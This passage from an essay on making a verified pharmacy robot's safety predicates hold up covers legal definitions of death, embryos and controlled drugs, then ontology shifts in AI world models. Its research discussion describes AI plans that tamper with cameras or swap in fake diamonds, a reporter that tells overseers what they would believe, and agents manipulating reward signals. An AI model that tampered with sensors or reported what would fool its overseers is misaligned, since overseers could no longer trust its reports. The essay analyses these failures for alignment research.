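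A loss of function is "irreversible" if it would last under every course of treatment that anyone could carry out, and "permanent" if it will last under the course that doctors actually follow. A new machine can therefore make a loss reversible without any change in the patient. Using "permanent" avoids this problem but makes death depend partly on a decision. A robot with a duty to help only living patients could make someone's loss permanent by declining to resuscitate them, and so release itself from the duty.

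In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee of 13 lawyers to revise the Act and invited more than 100 other participants, including doctors and organ procurement organisations. One proposal replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with three conditions that doctors do test: a permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center, in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, objected that doctors could then declare people in a persistent coma dead. This objection leaves out the other two conditions, which many people in a coma don't meet because they breathe on their own and have brainstem reflexes. But the critics were right that the new wording would openly count some people with partial brain function as dead, whereas the old wording does so only through the choice of tests. One committee member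 wanted to abolish brain death as a legal standard.

The commission paused the work in the autumn of 2023 because it feared that states with different views of death would not adopt a common text. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), who led the committee, confirmed the pause in *By Statute or by Common Law?* The 1980 wording still stands. Hospitals continue to declare brain death by the usual tests, so doctors apply a definition that legislators have been unable to agree on.

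### The beginning of a human life

The UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Parliament could define an embryo by fertilisation because every known human embryo had come from it. In 1996 scientists near Edinburgh cloned a sheep, Dolly, without fertilisation, by moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. An anti-abortion group argued in court that the Act did not cover a human embryo made this way, a reading that would have left human cloning unregulated.

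In November 2001 the High Court agreed that the definition did not cover a cloned embryo, and within three weeks Parliament passed a short law that banned placing such an embryo in a woman. Higher courts reversed the ruling. In 2003 the House of Lords held that Parliament had meant to regulate all live human embryos outside the body, and had mentioned fertilisation only because it knew of no other way to make one. In 2008 Parliament rewrote the definition to include an egg undergoing any process that could result in an embryo. A verifier with the condition "fertilised(x) = true" would have excluded the cloned embryo, with no way to take Parliament's purpose into account.

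The 2008 wording still mentions eggs, but researchers have since learned to grow, from stem cells alone, structures that resemble early embryos. The text also defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", which is circular, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether such a structure counts as an embryo.

Scientists have filled some of the gap themselves. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines serve as an international benchmark, divided embryo models into two kinds. "Integrated" models, which contained or could develop the cell types that support an embryo, such as those that form the placenta, needed stricter review than other models. BioNews reports that new experiments made this distinction hard to sustain. In June 2025 a working group recommended a revised definition of an embryo model and wider oversight. The society adopted these changes and dropped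 the distinction that August, in version 1.2 of its *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025).

The guidelines now call for oversight of all three-dimensional embryo models. They also prohibit placing a model in a womb and ectogenesis, which means growing a model outside the body until it could survive as a baby. These prohibitions should last longer than a definition of "embryo", because a laboratory can obey them without deciding whether its model is one. The minimum-distance rule for self-driving cars has the same advantage. But the prohibitions only cover actions that somebody thought to forbid, and they do not determine a model's legal status. *Developing an international framework for stem-cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and Moris, 2026) still includes legal questions among those to be addressed.

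### Lists of named drugs

The pharmacy robot's predicate Controlled(c) checks whether a compound is on a list. A list is the easiest kind of definition for a computer to apply. It covers a compound by accident only when someone makes a mistake about an individual entry, but it misses every drug that nobody has added yet.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had received reports of a cumulative total of 1,525 new psychoactive substances from 155 countries and territories by 6 August 2026 (UNODC, 2026). Countries reported 698 substances during 2025/6, including 110 that had not been reported before. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* puts the number on the global market in 2024 at 755, including 118 identified for the first time.

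At 118 a year, a new drug appears about every three days. A country that listed every new drug a year after it appeared would always be about 118 drugs behind. UNODC also estimates that a new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average, so a typical drug would be unlisted for more than half its time on the market.

The delay is partly a result of controlling drugs by listing them. In *R v Chapman* (2017), the English Court of Appeal described adding drugs to the UK's list as a cumbersome process that encourages producers to invent new drugs or slightly alter old ones. Producers exploit the list as an optimiser exploits a proxy, with the list standing in for dangerous drugs in general.

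These new drugs are rarely undetermined cases. A slightly altered opioid is an omission, like the moon at Thule, because it is plainly not on the list and few people doubt that legislators would have listed it if they had known about it.

### Definition by structural class

A class definition describes a core chemical structure and the kinds of change to it that the law also covers. A program can decide whether a molecule belongs to the class, even if nobody has ever made it. Legislators still have to foresee which changes chemists will make, but no longer each individual drug.

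The UK's definition of synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made drugs that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, has repeatedly needed correction. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended the first version in 2009. The government broadened it in 2012 and again in 2016, then changed it in 2019 so that it no longer covered legitimate compounds.

In *Further advice on the third generation synthetic cannabinoids* (2016), the ACMD reported that its proposed legal wording for these drugs accidentally covered two others that were already under stricter control, as well as zafirlukast, the active ingredient of an asthma medicine. The council corrected those mistakes before the law changed, but the version that came into force in December 2016 still covered many compounds with no psychoactive effect. Some were ordinary research chemicals, and according to the Home Office's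 *Circular 009/2019* (2019), organisations now needed a government licence to work with them.

The UK's class definition of nitazenes, a family of very potent synthetic opioids, was too narrow. It came into force on 15 January 2025, but the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs had already reported substances outside it the previous November. By October 2025 the council had found two more, and the government agreed to consult on a wider definition (Home Office, 2025). In September 2026 the policing minister announced another correction, to the class definition of synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants (Jones, 2026). This time the Home Office had first asked universities and industry whether the additional substances had legitimate uses, and found none.

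The United States' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), enacted in July, permanently put a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, under the strictest level of control. Temporary orders had covered the class since 2018. The Attorney General may publish a list of its members, but a substance that fits the definition is controlled even if it is missing from the list.

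The class of fentanyl-related substances contains thousands of chemicals, and the Congressional Research Service (2025), in *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, notes that the effects and medical value of many of them are unknown. This lack of knowledge appears to have kept the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) from permanently controlling the whole class on its own. Critics say the definition includes inactive substances and misses dangerous opioids with other structures. Some rival bills offered a faster way to remove controls on substances found to pose little risk. The Act has no such provision, so removing a substance included by mistake requires either the ordinary process or action by Congress.

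Both kinds of error arise because legislators care about what a drug does to people but use its chemical structure as a proxy. Molecules with similar structures often, but not always, have similar effects, so a definition based on structure cannot match the effects exactly.

### "Substantially similar"

The US Analogue Act of 1986 tried to cover altered drugs without describing the alterations. It treats a substance as a controlled drug if people are meant to consume it and it is an "analogue" of a drug on one of the two strictest lists. The definition of an analogue has three clauses:

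- S: its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a listed drug.
- E: its stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar to that of a listed drug, or greater.
- R: someone represents or intends it to have such an effect.

Even the logic of this definition was disputed. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), prosecutors in Colorado read the clauses as S ∨ E ∨ R, so that any one was enough. Judge Lewis Babcock objected that concentrated alcohol and caffeine would then be analogues, as would powdered sugar if somebody claimed it was cocaine. He read the definition as S ∧ (E ∨ R). The House of Representatives had approved a version with "and" after the first clause, but the final text omitted the word without explanation. The problem was ambiguity, as with Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and it persisted. A later appeals decision, available on FindLaw, mentions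 one court that stated the test with "or" and another that declined to choose between the two readings.

Babcock's reading left open what "substantially similar" means. The defendants had allegedly sold AET, which a drug company had marketed as an antidepressant in 1960. One DEA chemist testified that its structure was substantially similar to those of two listed drugs, and another testified that it was not. They looked at different parts of the molecule, and the first conceded that reputable scientists disagree even about the method for judging similarity. A federal prosecutor had declined an earlier case against Forbes for this reason. Babcock dismissed the charges because the definition, as applied to AET, had "no core meaning", which in Hart's terms put the substance entirely in the penumbra.

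The ruling was narrow, since Babcock accepted that the phrase might be clear enough for other substances. Another appeals court, in a decision published on Justia, rejected a vagueness argument that relied on *Forbes*. The DEA settled AET's status in 1993 by adding it to the list of controlled drugs.

The US Supreme Court took a different approach in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about "bath salts", recreational drugs with effects similar to those of cocaine. It held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it an analogue. The court added that this requirement reduces concerns about vagueness. It protects people who could not tell that a substance was covered, but it doesn't determine which substances are covered. In a brief for the case, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (2015) argued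 that federal appeals courts used markedly different tests of structural similarity. The association represents defendants' lawyers and had an interest in making this argument, but *Forbes* supports the claim that scientists had no agreed test.

A computer can measure similarity if someone first chooses a measure. One common method turns each molecule into a "fingerprint", a list of the structural features that it contains. If one molecule has a features, another has b, and they share c, their Tanimoto similarity is

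c / (a + b − c)

If one molecule has 50 features, another has 40, and they share 30, then they have 60 distinct features between them and their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Franco, Porta and colleagues (2014), in *The use of 2D fingerprint methods*, tested such measures for a European law that protects medicines for rare diseases from similar competitors. They asked 143 experts to judge 100 pairs of molecules and found that the experts' judgments were strongly related to the computed scores.

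This suggests that a program could predict what most chemists would say about an ordinary pair of medicines, but it would be less reliable for a molecule designed to get a low score. The researchers also used six kinds of fingerprint, which can give different scores for the same pair. The Analogue Act specifies neither a fingerprint nor a cut-off, so whoever supplied them would be writing a new definition. The program would still decide only clause S, since E depends on the nervous system and R on what a seller says or intends.

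### Definition by effect

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effects rather than their chemical structure. It covers any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. On its own, this definition would ban the sale of coffee, so the Act exempts substances including caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines. It also exempts controlled drugs because another law already covers them.

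A new drug falls under this definition as soon as somebody makes it. But a program can't determine from the drug's chemical structure alone whether the definition covers it. The program could at best predict the drug's effect, and in court the prosecution needs evidence from laboratory tests and expert witnesses.

Even a perfect prediction of a substance's effect would sometimes be insufficient to classify it. Nitrous oxide relieves pain in dentistry and childbirth, propels whipped cream from cans and makes people feel euphoric. Four people convicted of possessing it with intent to supply argued in *Chapman* that it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because manufacturers had made the canisters for catering and the defendants meant to supply them for recreation. It noted that chemically identical products may fall inside or outside the definition of a medicine, depending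 on the circumstances.

In the pharmacy robot's model, the variable item would be "nitrous oxide" both in a dental clinic and at a festival, so no predicate on item alone could classify both cases correctly. The model would need another variable for the purpose of the supply, but purpose is hard to observe. For example, one of the defendants, who had 13,800 canisters in storage, said they were for whipping cream.

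"Poppers", liquids whose vapour people inhale for a brief high, raised the question of whether the Act covered indirect effects on the mind. They widen blood vessels, and their effect on the mind may be only an indirect result of this. In 2016 the ACMD advised that the Act did not cover indirect effects, and the government agreed, as BBC News reported in *Ministers decide not to ban 'poppers'*. The minister, Bradley (2016), said in a letter that the government would ask law enforcement agencies to follow this reading. In 2018, however, the Court of Appeal ruled in a case about nitrous oxide that indirect effects count.

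Poppers themselves had not changed in those two years. In *Alkyl nitrites* (2024), the ACMD concluded that suppliers now appeared to be at risk of prosecution, though it knew of no actual cases, and recommended adding poppers to the exemptions. This case is closer to open texture than evading lists of controlled drugs is, because people had used words like "psychoactive" for decades without having to decide whether it mattered how a substance reached the brain, and under the new Act they had to decide.

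The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) reports mixed results. Within six months of the Act taking effect, police forces had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs. Courts had rejected all three types of legal challenge to the Act's coverage, and the government had not yet needed to amend the exemptions. New drugs still appeared in the UK, although the review had few observations to go on. It suggested that producers might still want to avoid the older drug law, which has heavier penalties, or the laws of other countries. In 2023, Parliament also made nitrous oxide a controlled drug under the older law.

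### Which definitions lasted

| Technique | Can a computer decide from the structure? | What it wrongly includes | What it misses | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | Yes | Very little | Every new drug, until someone adds it | Legislators and drug agencies |
| Structural class | Yes | Inactive compounds, research chemicals, an occasional medicine | Drugs just outside the class, and unrelated drugs with the same effect | Expert advisers, ministers and legislators |
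| "Substantially similar" | Only in part, and only after someone chooses a measure and a cut-off | Arguably, old medicines such as AET | Dangerous drugs with a new structure | Judges, juries and drug agencies, one substance at a time |
| Effect | No | Coffee and alcohol without the exemptions, and perhaps poppers | Harmful drugs that do not affect the mind | Judges, and ministers through exemptions |

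Definition by effect has worked best, judged by how well the original wording handles drugs that did not exist when Parliament wrote it. The Act is only ten years old, however, and it has lasted partly because it leaves so much to laboratories and courts. The Analogue Act has lasted much longer for the same reason, but verdicts under it depend on which expert a jury believes. Lawyers can work with such definitions because a trial takes months and considers a single substance, but the pharmacy robot cannot wait for a trial.

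Among the techniques that a program can apply by itself, structural classes have worked better than lists of names because each class covers many drugs in advance. But the classes still need regular updates. The UK changed its definition of synthetic cannabinoids three times in ten years, and its nitazene definition was out of date before it took effect. A hospital pharmacy has an easier task than the police, because it buys from licensed manufacturers and has little reason to stock a drug that appeared last month. A list of names supplemented by class definitions would probably work well for the robot, as long as someone updates both and reruns the proof after each change.

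The pharmacy could take those updates from existing institutions, such as the ACMD in Britain and the DEA in the United States, which employ chemists to watch the market. It has no comparable source for the definition of "human". Judges and then Parliament extended the definition of an embryo to clones, and a scientific society with no legal powers wrote the current guidance for embryo models. The official body revising the statute on death gave up after two years, so the hospital's engineers would have to choose between the words of the 1980 Act and the tests its doctors use.

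## What happens to a predicate when the world model changes its basic categories?

Each of the pharmacy's predicates is a function on the states of one model. If engineers replace that model, Harmed and Controlled have no values until somebody defines them for the new states. A robot in service for years will go through several such ontology shifts, because chemists and doctors keep revising their categories. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls it an ontological crisis when an AI agent's goal loses its definition in this way. The agent cannot plan until the goal has a meaning in the new ontology.

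### Four kinds of shift

A thesis from the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that researchers have treated a range of problems, some much harder than others, as a single problem. For a predicate, the difficulty depends largely on how the new categories correspond to the old ones.

| Shift | Example | Effect on a predicate |
|---|---|---|
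| Split | A model that ignored the difference between mirror-image molecules now records it. "Methorphan" becomes dextromethorphan, a common cough medicine, and levomethorphan, a controlled opioid | Both new categories inherit the old verdict, which may be wrong for one of them |
| Merger | Doctors once listed consumption (of the lungs) and scrofula (of the neck glands) as separate diseases. After Robert Koch found the bacterium in 1882, they came to class both as tuberculosis | A rule that covered only consumption has no verdict for "tuberculosis" |
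| Elimination | Medieval physicians blamed many illnesses on black bile, one of the four fluids in their theory of the body. Modern medicine has no such fluid | "Has too much black bile" corresponds to nothing |
| Redrawing | A records system replaces the age bands 0–17 and 18–64 with 0–15 and 16–64 | A rule for patients aged 18 and over has no verdict for the band 16–64 |

A new state straddles a predicate if it corresponds to several old states and the predicate is true of some of them and false of others. "Tuberculosis" and the band 16–64 are both examples.

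De Blanc imagines an agent that keeps a room at a certain temperature, which its classical physics model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, that model may not include atoms. The agent would then have lost the category its goal depended on, even though people would still say that the room has a temperature.

### A map from the new states to the old

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same in every ontology. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by maximising a reward signal. De Blanc rejects the idea because designers care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate the signal instead. The pharmacy has the same reason to use predicates about patients rather than alarms.

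De Blanc keeps the old goal and translates each new state into old ones. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one, and U a function that gives each state of O₀ a utility. If φ is a map from O₁ to O₀, then U(φ(s)) gives a utility for every new state s. An old predicate P can be carried over in the same way, as P(φ(s)). De Blanc lets φ spread a new state over several old ones with weights that add up to 1, so φ is a matrix with a row for each old state and a column for each new one.

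The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the sensors give a reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, holds the probabilities of the readings in each state. Both ontologies must have the same actions and the same possible readings.

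De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should simply match the states up, and if they are nearly identical it should nearly do so. To get this, the method looks for φ together with a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new. (Despite its name, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.) A good pair of maps lets each model do the work of the other:

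1. Take a new state and translate it into the old ontology with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, starting from an old state.
5. Check that each state and its translation give similar sensor readings.

Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar when each can imitate the other step by step, so this is an approximate form of bisimulation. To measure the errors, de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions p and q is D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when q equals p, and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For matrices, D adds up the divergences of the columns. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimise

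Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, so the matrices generally have the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows the paper's description in words.

### The corridor with a fifth cell

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

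A program started from random values for both maps and kept making small changes that improved the score. It found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

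The bottom row shows the translated goal. "At the right end" has a weight of 1 in the new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent should go to the new right end, as most people would expect.

Suppose the rule had been that a robot must never park in the second cell. The second row gives 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The new cell 2 is clearly off limits, but the middle cell counts as "the second cell" to degree 0.503. A predicate has to be true or false, so somebody must choose a threshold.

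No threshold works well. In the old model, the robot was always in exactly one of the four cells. With a threshold of 0.4, a robot in the middle cell counts as being in both the second and third cells, and with a threshold of 0.6 it counts as being in neither. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict depends on which of two equally good solutions is used. The corridor is symmetric and the criterion treats left and right alike, so the mirror image of the published solution has exactly the same score. In the mirror image, the middle cell's weight for "second cell" is 0.496, which falls below the threshold, so the robot breaks the rule under one solution and obeys it under the other.

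The weight of 0.503 comes from comparing two models and doesn't express uncertainty about where the robot is. The robot's location in the third of five cells may be known with certainty, and more observation would not change the weight.

This problem has the same source as the one with "mother". In a corridor of four cells, the cell one step from the left end is also the cell two steps from the right end, so someone writing a rule about "the second cell" didn't have to choose between these descriptions. In a corridor of five, they pick out cells 2 and 3. Similarly, "the right end" used to be the same cell as "three steps from the left end", which is now cell 4. De Blanc concedes that the agent might stop one step short of the new end for this sort of reason, though this stretches plausibility. The last cell is the preferred reading of "the right end" because the sensors report it.

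A goal carries over more easily than a prohibition here. An agent whose goal was to stand in the second cell could go to the new cell 2, where the weight is 1, and ignore the doubtful cell. A prohibition has to classify every place where the robot might stop. A prohibition may still carry over if its boundary lies elsewhere. For example, "at neither end" combines the second and third rows, which gives the middle cell a weight of 1, apart from rounding.

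Sometimes the purpose of a rule settles what the translation leaves undecided. If the hospital banned parking in the second cell because a fire door opens into it, an engineer can check which of the five cells has the door. The criterion cannot use this fact, because neither model contains a door. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous models and time steps of different lengths.

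### When a safety proof survives

Suppose a certificate states that, in the old model, the robot has less than a one in ten thousand chance of reaching a state where the predicate P is true. P marks the forbidden states. Suppose also that φ assigns exactly one old state to each new state, with no fractions. The certificate carries over to the new model if three conditions hold:

1. The new starting state translates to the old starting state.
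2. Whatever the new model allows to happen after an action, including the sensor readings, translates into something that the old model already allowed, with the same probabilities.
3. Every new state that ought to be forbidden translates to an old state where P is true.

The first two conditions ensure that translating any possible day in the new model, state by state, gives a day that the old proof covered, with the same probability. The third ensures that if the robot reaches a forbidden state in the new model, the translated day contains a forbidden state too. The chance of a violation in the new model therefore cannot exceed the old bound. Under these conditions, the new model refines the old one, and the old one is a sound abstraction of it.

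A split can meet all three conditions. Suppose the old schedule listed methorphan as controlled, and the model then separates its two forms, one a cough medicine and the other an opioid. Both forms count as controlled and the proof still holds, but the robot refuses to hand over the cough medicine. If the old schedule instead left methorphan off because pharmacists thought only of the cough medicine, the third condition fails. The proof still holds for the translated predicate, but that predicate lets the robot give the opioid to anyone.

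When the new model merges or redraws categories, there may be no suitable φ. For example, a patient in the band 16–64 has no single counterpart among the old states. If the designers forbid every new state that covers both permitted and forbidden old states, they avoid the worst mistakes, but they need a new safety proof, which may not exist. No robot can both serve adult patients and avoid handing a drug to anyone in the band 16–64.

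The corridor also has no exact translation. The sensor readings force the new cell 1 to translate to the old cell 1. Moving right once takes both models to their second cells, so these must match, and so must the third cells. After another move, the robot is at the right end in the old model, but in the new one it is in cell 4, where the sensors report neither end, so these cells cannot match. Although the predicate "at the right end" carries over, proofs that use it may not, because three moves to the right always reach the right end in the old model but it can take four in the new one.

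The pharmacy's harm rule compares the working robot with an idle one on the same day, so it needs a stronger version of the second condition, in which the translation matches the working and idle runs as a pair. Two models can predict the same recovery rates with and without the robot, yet differ on which patients would have recovered anyway, as with the two treatments that had the same survival rate but different expected harm. If researchers discover that a drug works like the more harmful of those treatments, the predicted survival rates stay the same, but the proof of harmlessness no longer holds.

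Redoing a proof now takes much less work than it used to, and the owners of an explicit world model know when they have changed it. They can rerun the verifier the same day, but it cannot determine which new predicate they should use.

### One rule, several successors

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" for what happens when an idea that was clear in one imperfect model becomes unclear in a better one. In a factory where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, a sorting machine is instructed to count the red objects. If a more detailed model records colour and shape separately, the instruction has at least two natural successors, "count red things" and "count cubes". Both give the same count for everything the factory has made so far, but different counts if it makes a red egg. A rule splinters if its natural successors give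 different results in situations that could really arise, or if it has no natural successor.

The definition depends on the word "natural". Without it, every rule would splinter, because "count red things, except the one that arrives next Tuesday" also agrees with all past cases. Excluding such successors requires a standard of simplicity, and a successor that is simple in terms of one set of variables may be complicated in terms of another. The definition is still useful because it doesn't count every change of model as splintering. If the factory starts to distinguish reddish purple from red, and all reddish-purple objects are cubes, the two successors still agree. Designers only need to fix the rule when a change makes the successors disagree.

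John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* traces the difficulty to the variables that people's values depend on. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they can't observe directly. These are latent variables in people's models of the world, like health(x) in the pharmacy. People also want the real thing rather than their own estimate of it, so a patient who wants to be healthy isn't satisfied with a chart that says so. Wentworth also asks what an AI should do when somebody values something that may not exist, such as the happiness of ghosts.

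The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a latent variable in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that uses the person's model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, but if it uses a better model, the variables the person cares about may be undefined.

Some latent variables are more likely than ghosts to have a counterpart in a new world model. Wentworth points out that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that an observer can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different model would also have reason to notice the pattern. Researchers studying natural latents are trying to make this idea precise. The predicate health(x) may carry over only in part. A working heart is a pattern like a tree, but the scale from 0 to 1 combines pain, mobility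 and life expectancy in proportions that somebody chose.

In a reply to the essay, one reader argued that an AI should learn which ways of adapting to a lost category people endorse, rather than have researchers find a general rule of correspondence and impose it from outside. People have lost categories they cared about before, and they have views on how to proceed. Someone who stops believing in ghosts, for example, may still honour the wishes of the dead, or may stop caring about them. This approach seems right when a category is eliminated, because a translation map then has nothing to translate it to. It is less helpful for a verifier, which must have the answer in advance.

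### Finding the map inside a trained model

In the cases so far, people could inspect both ontologies. But an AI system that learns its model from data may have categories that no person chose or can read. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the problem of matching such a model with a human one "ontology identification". In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the work, describes learning to map between the two models as the core difficulty the work discusses.

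*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans leave a fake diamond on the pedestal or tamper with the camera. The AI's internal model must represent the tampering somehow, since it predicts the video correctly. The goal is therefore to train a "reporter", an extra network that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

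People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters do equally well on those. One, the direct translator, identifies which parts of the AI's model correspond to the diamond and reports what they imply. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters.

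Training that favours simplicity might not produce the direct translator, even though it only needs to locate the diamond, not reproduce a whole human view of the world. Christiano and colleagues argue that the translation gets longer as the AI's model gets larger and stranger, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the AI reasons in terms of particle fields, a definition of "diamond" or "person" in those terms may be longer than a description of human thinking. They also examine several other ways to penalise the human simulator and find a possible failure for each, though they don't rule out that a cleverly chosen set of training cases could work.

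The same objection applies to de Blanc's criterion, as they note. In the pharmacy, suppose the old model has two states, "patient well", in which the monitor is silent, and "patient ill", in which it sounds an alarm. The new model adds a third state, "patient ill, monitor disconnected". If φ translates this state to "patient ill", the old model predicts an alarm with certainty but the monitor is silent, so the divergence is infinite. If φ translates it to "patient well", the old model correctly predicts silence. The criterion therefore selects the second translation, under which the patient is well and Harmed is false.

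This is a serious defect in any method that judges a translation by how well it reproduces sensor readings, and it has nothing to do with open texture, because the patient is plainly ill. Christiano and colleagues deliberately restrict themselves to such plain cases and set aside model splintering, which they describe as the other half of ontology identification. Even for the plain cases, they have no general procedure for recognising the right correspondence, though they expect that people who saw it might find it obvious. They also doubt that the mismatch will resemble a clean change of physical theory, and worry more about "messy" models whose parts don't correspond to anything people would call a concept.

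### Exact conditions for a translation

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives conditions under which one ontology can replace another without loss. It studies people who rate an AI's behaviour but may misunderstand what the AI did. In its theory, a person's ontology λ gives each possible course of events ξ a list of feature strengths, and the person values ξ by a weighted sum of these strengths. A second function, ε, gives the strengths the person believes are present after an observation o.

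Suppose that an AI developer has a different model of the same person, with functions λ̂ and ε̂ over other features. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ from the developer's features to the person's, and it is belief-compatible if it handles beliefs as well as facts:

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ, and Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o) for every o

If such a Ψ exists, the developer's model can represent everything the person might value and every rating they might give. Lang and Forré prove that if the model is also complete, meaning that the ratings leave no ambiguity about the values, the developer can recover the person's values exactly without learning the person's ontology.

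Two examples show what completeness involves. In the first, a child, Alice, rates four stories at −3, 1, 0 and 4. Each story contains known amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Solving four equations gives Alice's weights as −2, 2, 1 and −1, so a program can predict her opinion of any other story from its features. In the second, reviewers rate pieces of computer code and never notice a security flaw. Their ratings fit both a value function that rewards such flaws and one that punishes them. Adding one piece of code in which the reviewers do notice the flaw removes the ambiguity.

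The condition on Ψ means that, after an ontology shift, two courses of events with the same new features must also have the same old ones, since Ψ gives a single result for both. Splitting a category meets this requirement. If the new model separates methorphan into its two forms, the grams of methorphan that the robot handed over are the sum of the grams of each form, which is a linear function. Merging categories usually fails the requirement, because a sum does not determine the two amounts that were added.

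Linearity is a strong requirement for a yes-or-no predicate. Suppose a dose above 5 grams counts as an overdose. Then 4 grams has the value 0 and 8 grams has the value 1, but a linear function that gives 0 for 4 grams must also give 0 for 8. So the developer's model would need a separate feature for overdoses. Lang and Forré hope that large AI models already contain enough features of this kind. They find sparse autoencoders encouraging, because these tools map a language model's internal activity linearly to concepts that people can interpret. They offer this as a proposal for future experiments.

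Their theory also assumes that λ gives every possible course of events a definite list of feature strengths, even if no person could compute it. This causes no problem for a feature like "grams of morphine". But if "harm" is one of the features, the theory assumes there is already an answer to how much harm every possible case involves, including the case of a patient whom a drug has made content but unambitious. Where open texture leaves λ without a value, Ψ has no value to match.

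### An agent that never changes its ontology

In an online discussion of what happens when methods like de Blanc's fail, one commenter objected that some agents could never have an ontological crisis. De Blanc's agent explicitly switches from one ontology to another. Suppose instead that designers give an agent a fixed set of hypotheses, all in one ontology, with a prior probability for each. The agent learns by shifting probability between these hypotheses, so it can never adopt a new ontology. When facts don't fit, it either becomes steadily more confused or finds a clumsy way to model them in the old terms, but its goal keeps a definite value throughout.

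In one thought experiment, an AI has the goal of making as much diamond as possible, and all its hypotheses describe worlds made of indivisible atoms. Then it observes nuclear reactions. The simplest hypothesis that fits might be that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating a world with nuclear physics. "Carbon atom" still has a precise meaning in that hypothesis, but it now refers to parts of the imaginary computer, so the diamonds that people can touch no longer count as diamond.

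Keeping the ontology fixed is no better for a specification. The formula keeps its meaning and the old certificate remains mathematically correct, but the formula no longer matches what happens in the hospital. If the pharmacy's model cannot represent yeast that makes morphine, it might explain a patient's drowsiness after swallowing a capsule as a random fall in health on a day when the robot handed over nothing, which makes Illegal false. If engineers change the ontology instead, a predicate without a definition stops the verifier, and somebody has to look at the problem.

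The objection does identify a warning sign, since an agent that forces new facts into old categories tends to make worse predictions or need longer explanations, and a monitor could watch for both. In the guaranteed safe AI framework, the world model is separate from the AI system, so the model's ontology changes only when people, or AI tools working for them, revise it. That removes the danger that an agent reinterprets its own goal unsupervised, but people still have to decide what the old words should mean in the revised model.

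### How a shift can expose open texture

Ontology shift and open texture can occur separately, because the first is a change in the description and the second is a gap in what use and facts together determine. Every patient in the band 16–64 has a definite age, so the rule about adults has a right answer for each of them, even though the new records no longer show it. The two forms of methorphan are also clear cases, since the law controls one and not the other. The contented patient, however, is an undetermined case even if nobody ever changes the model.

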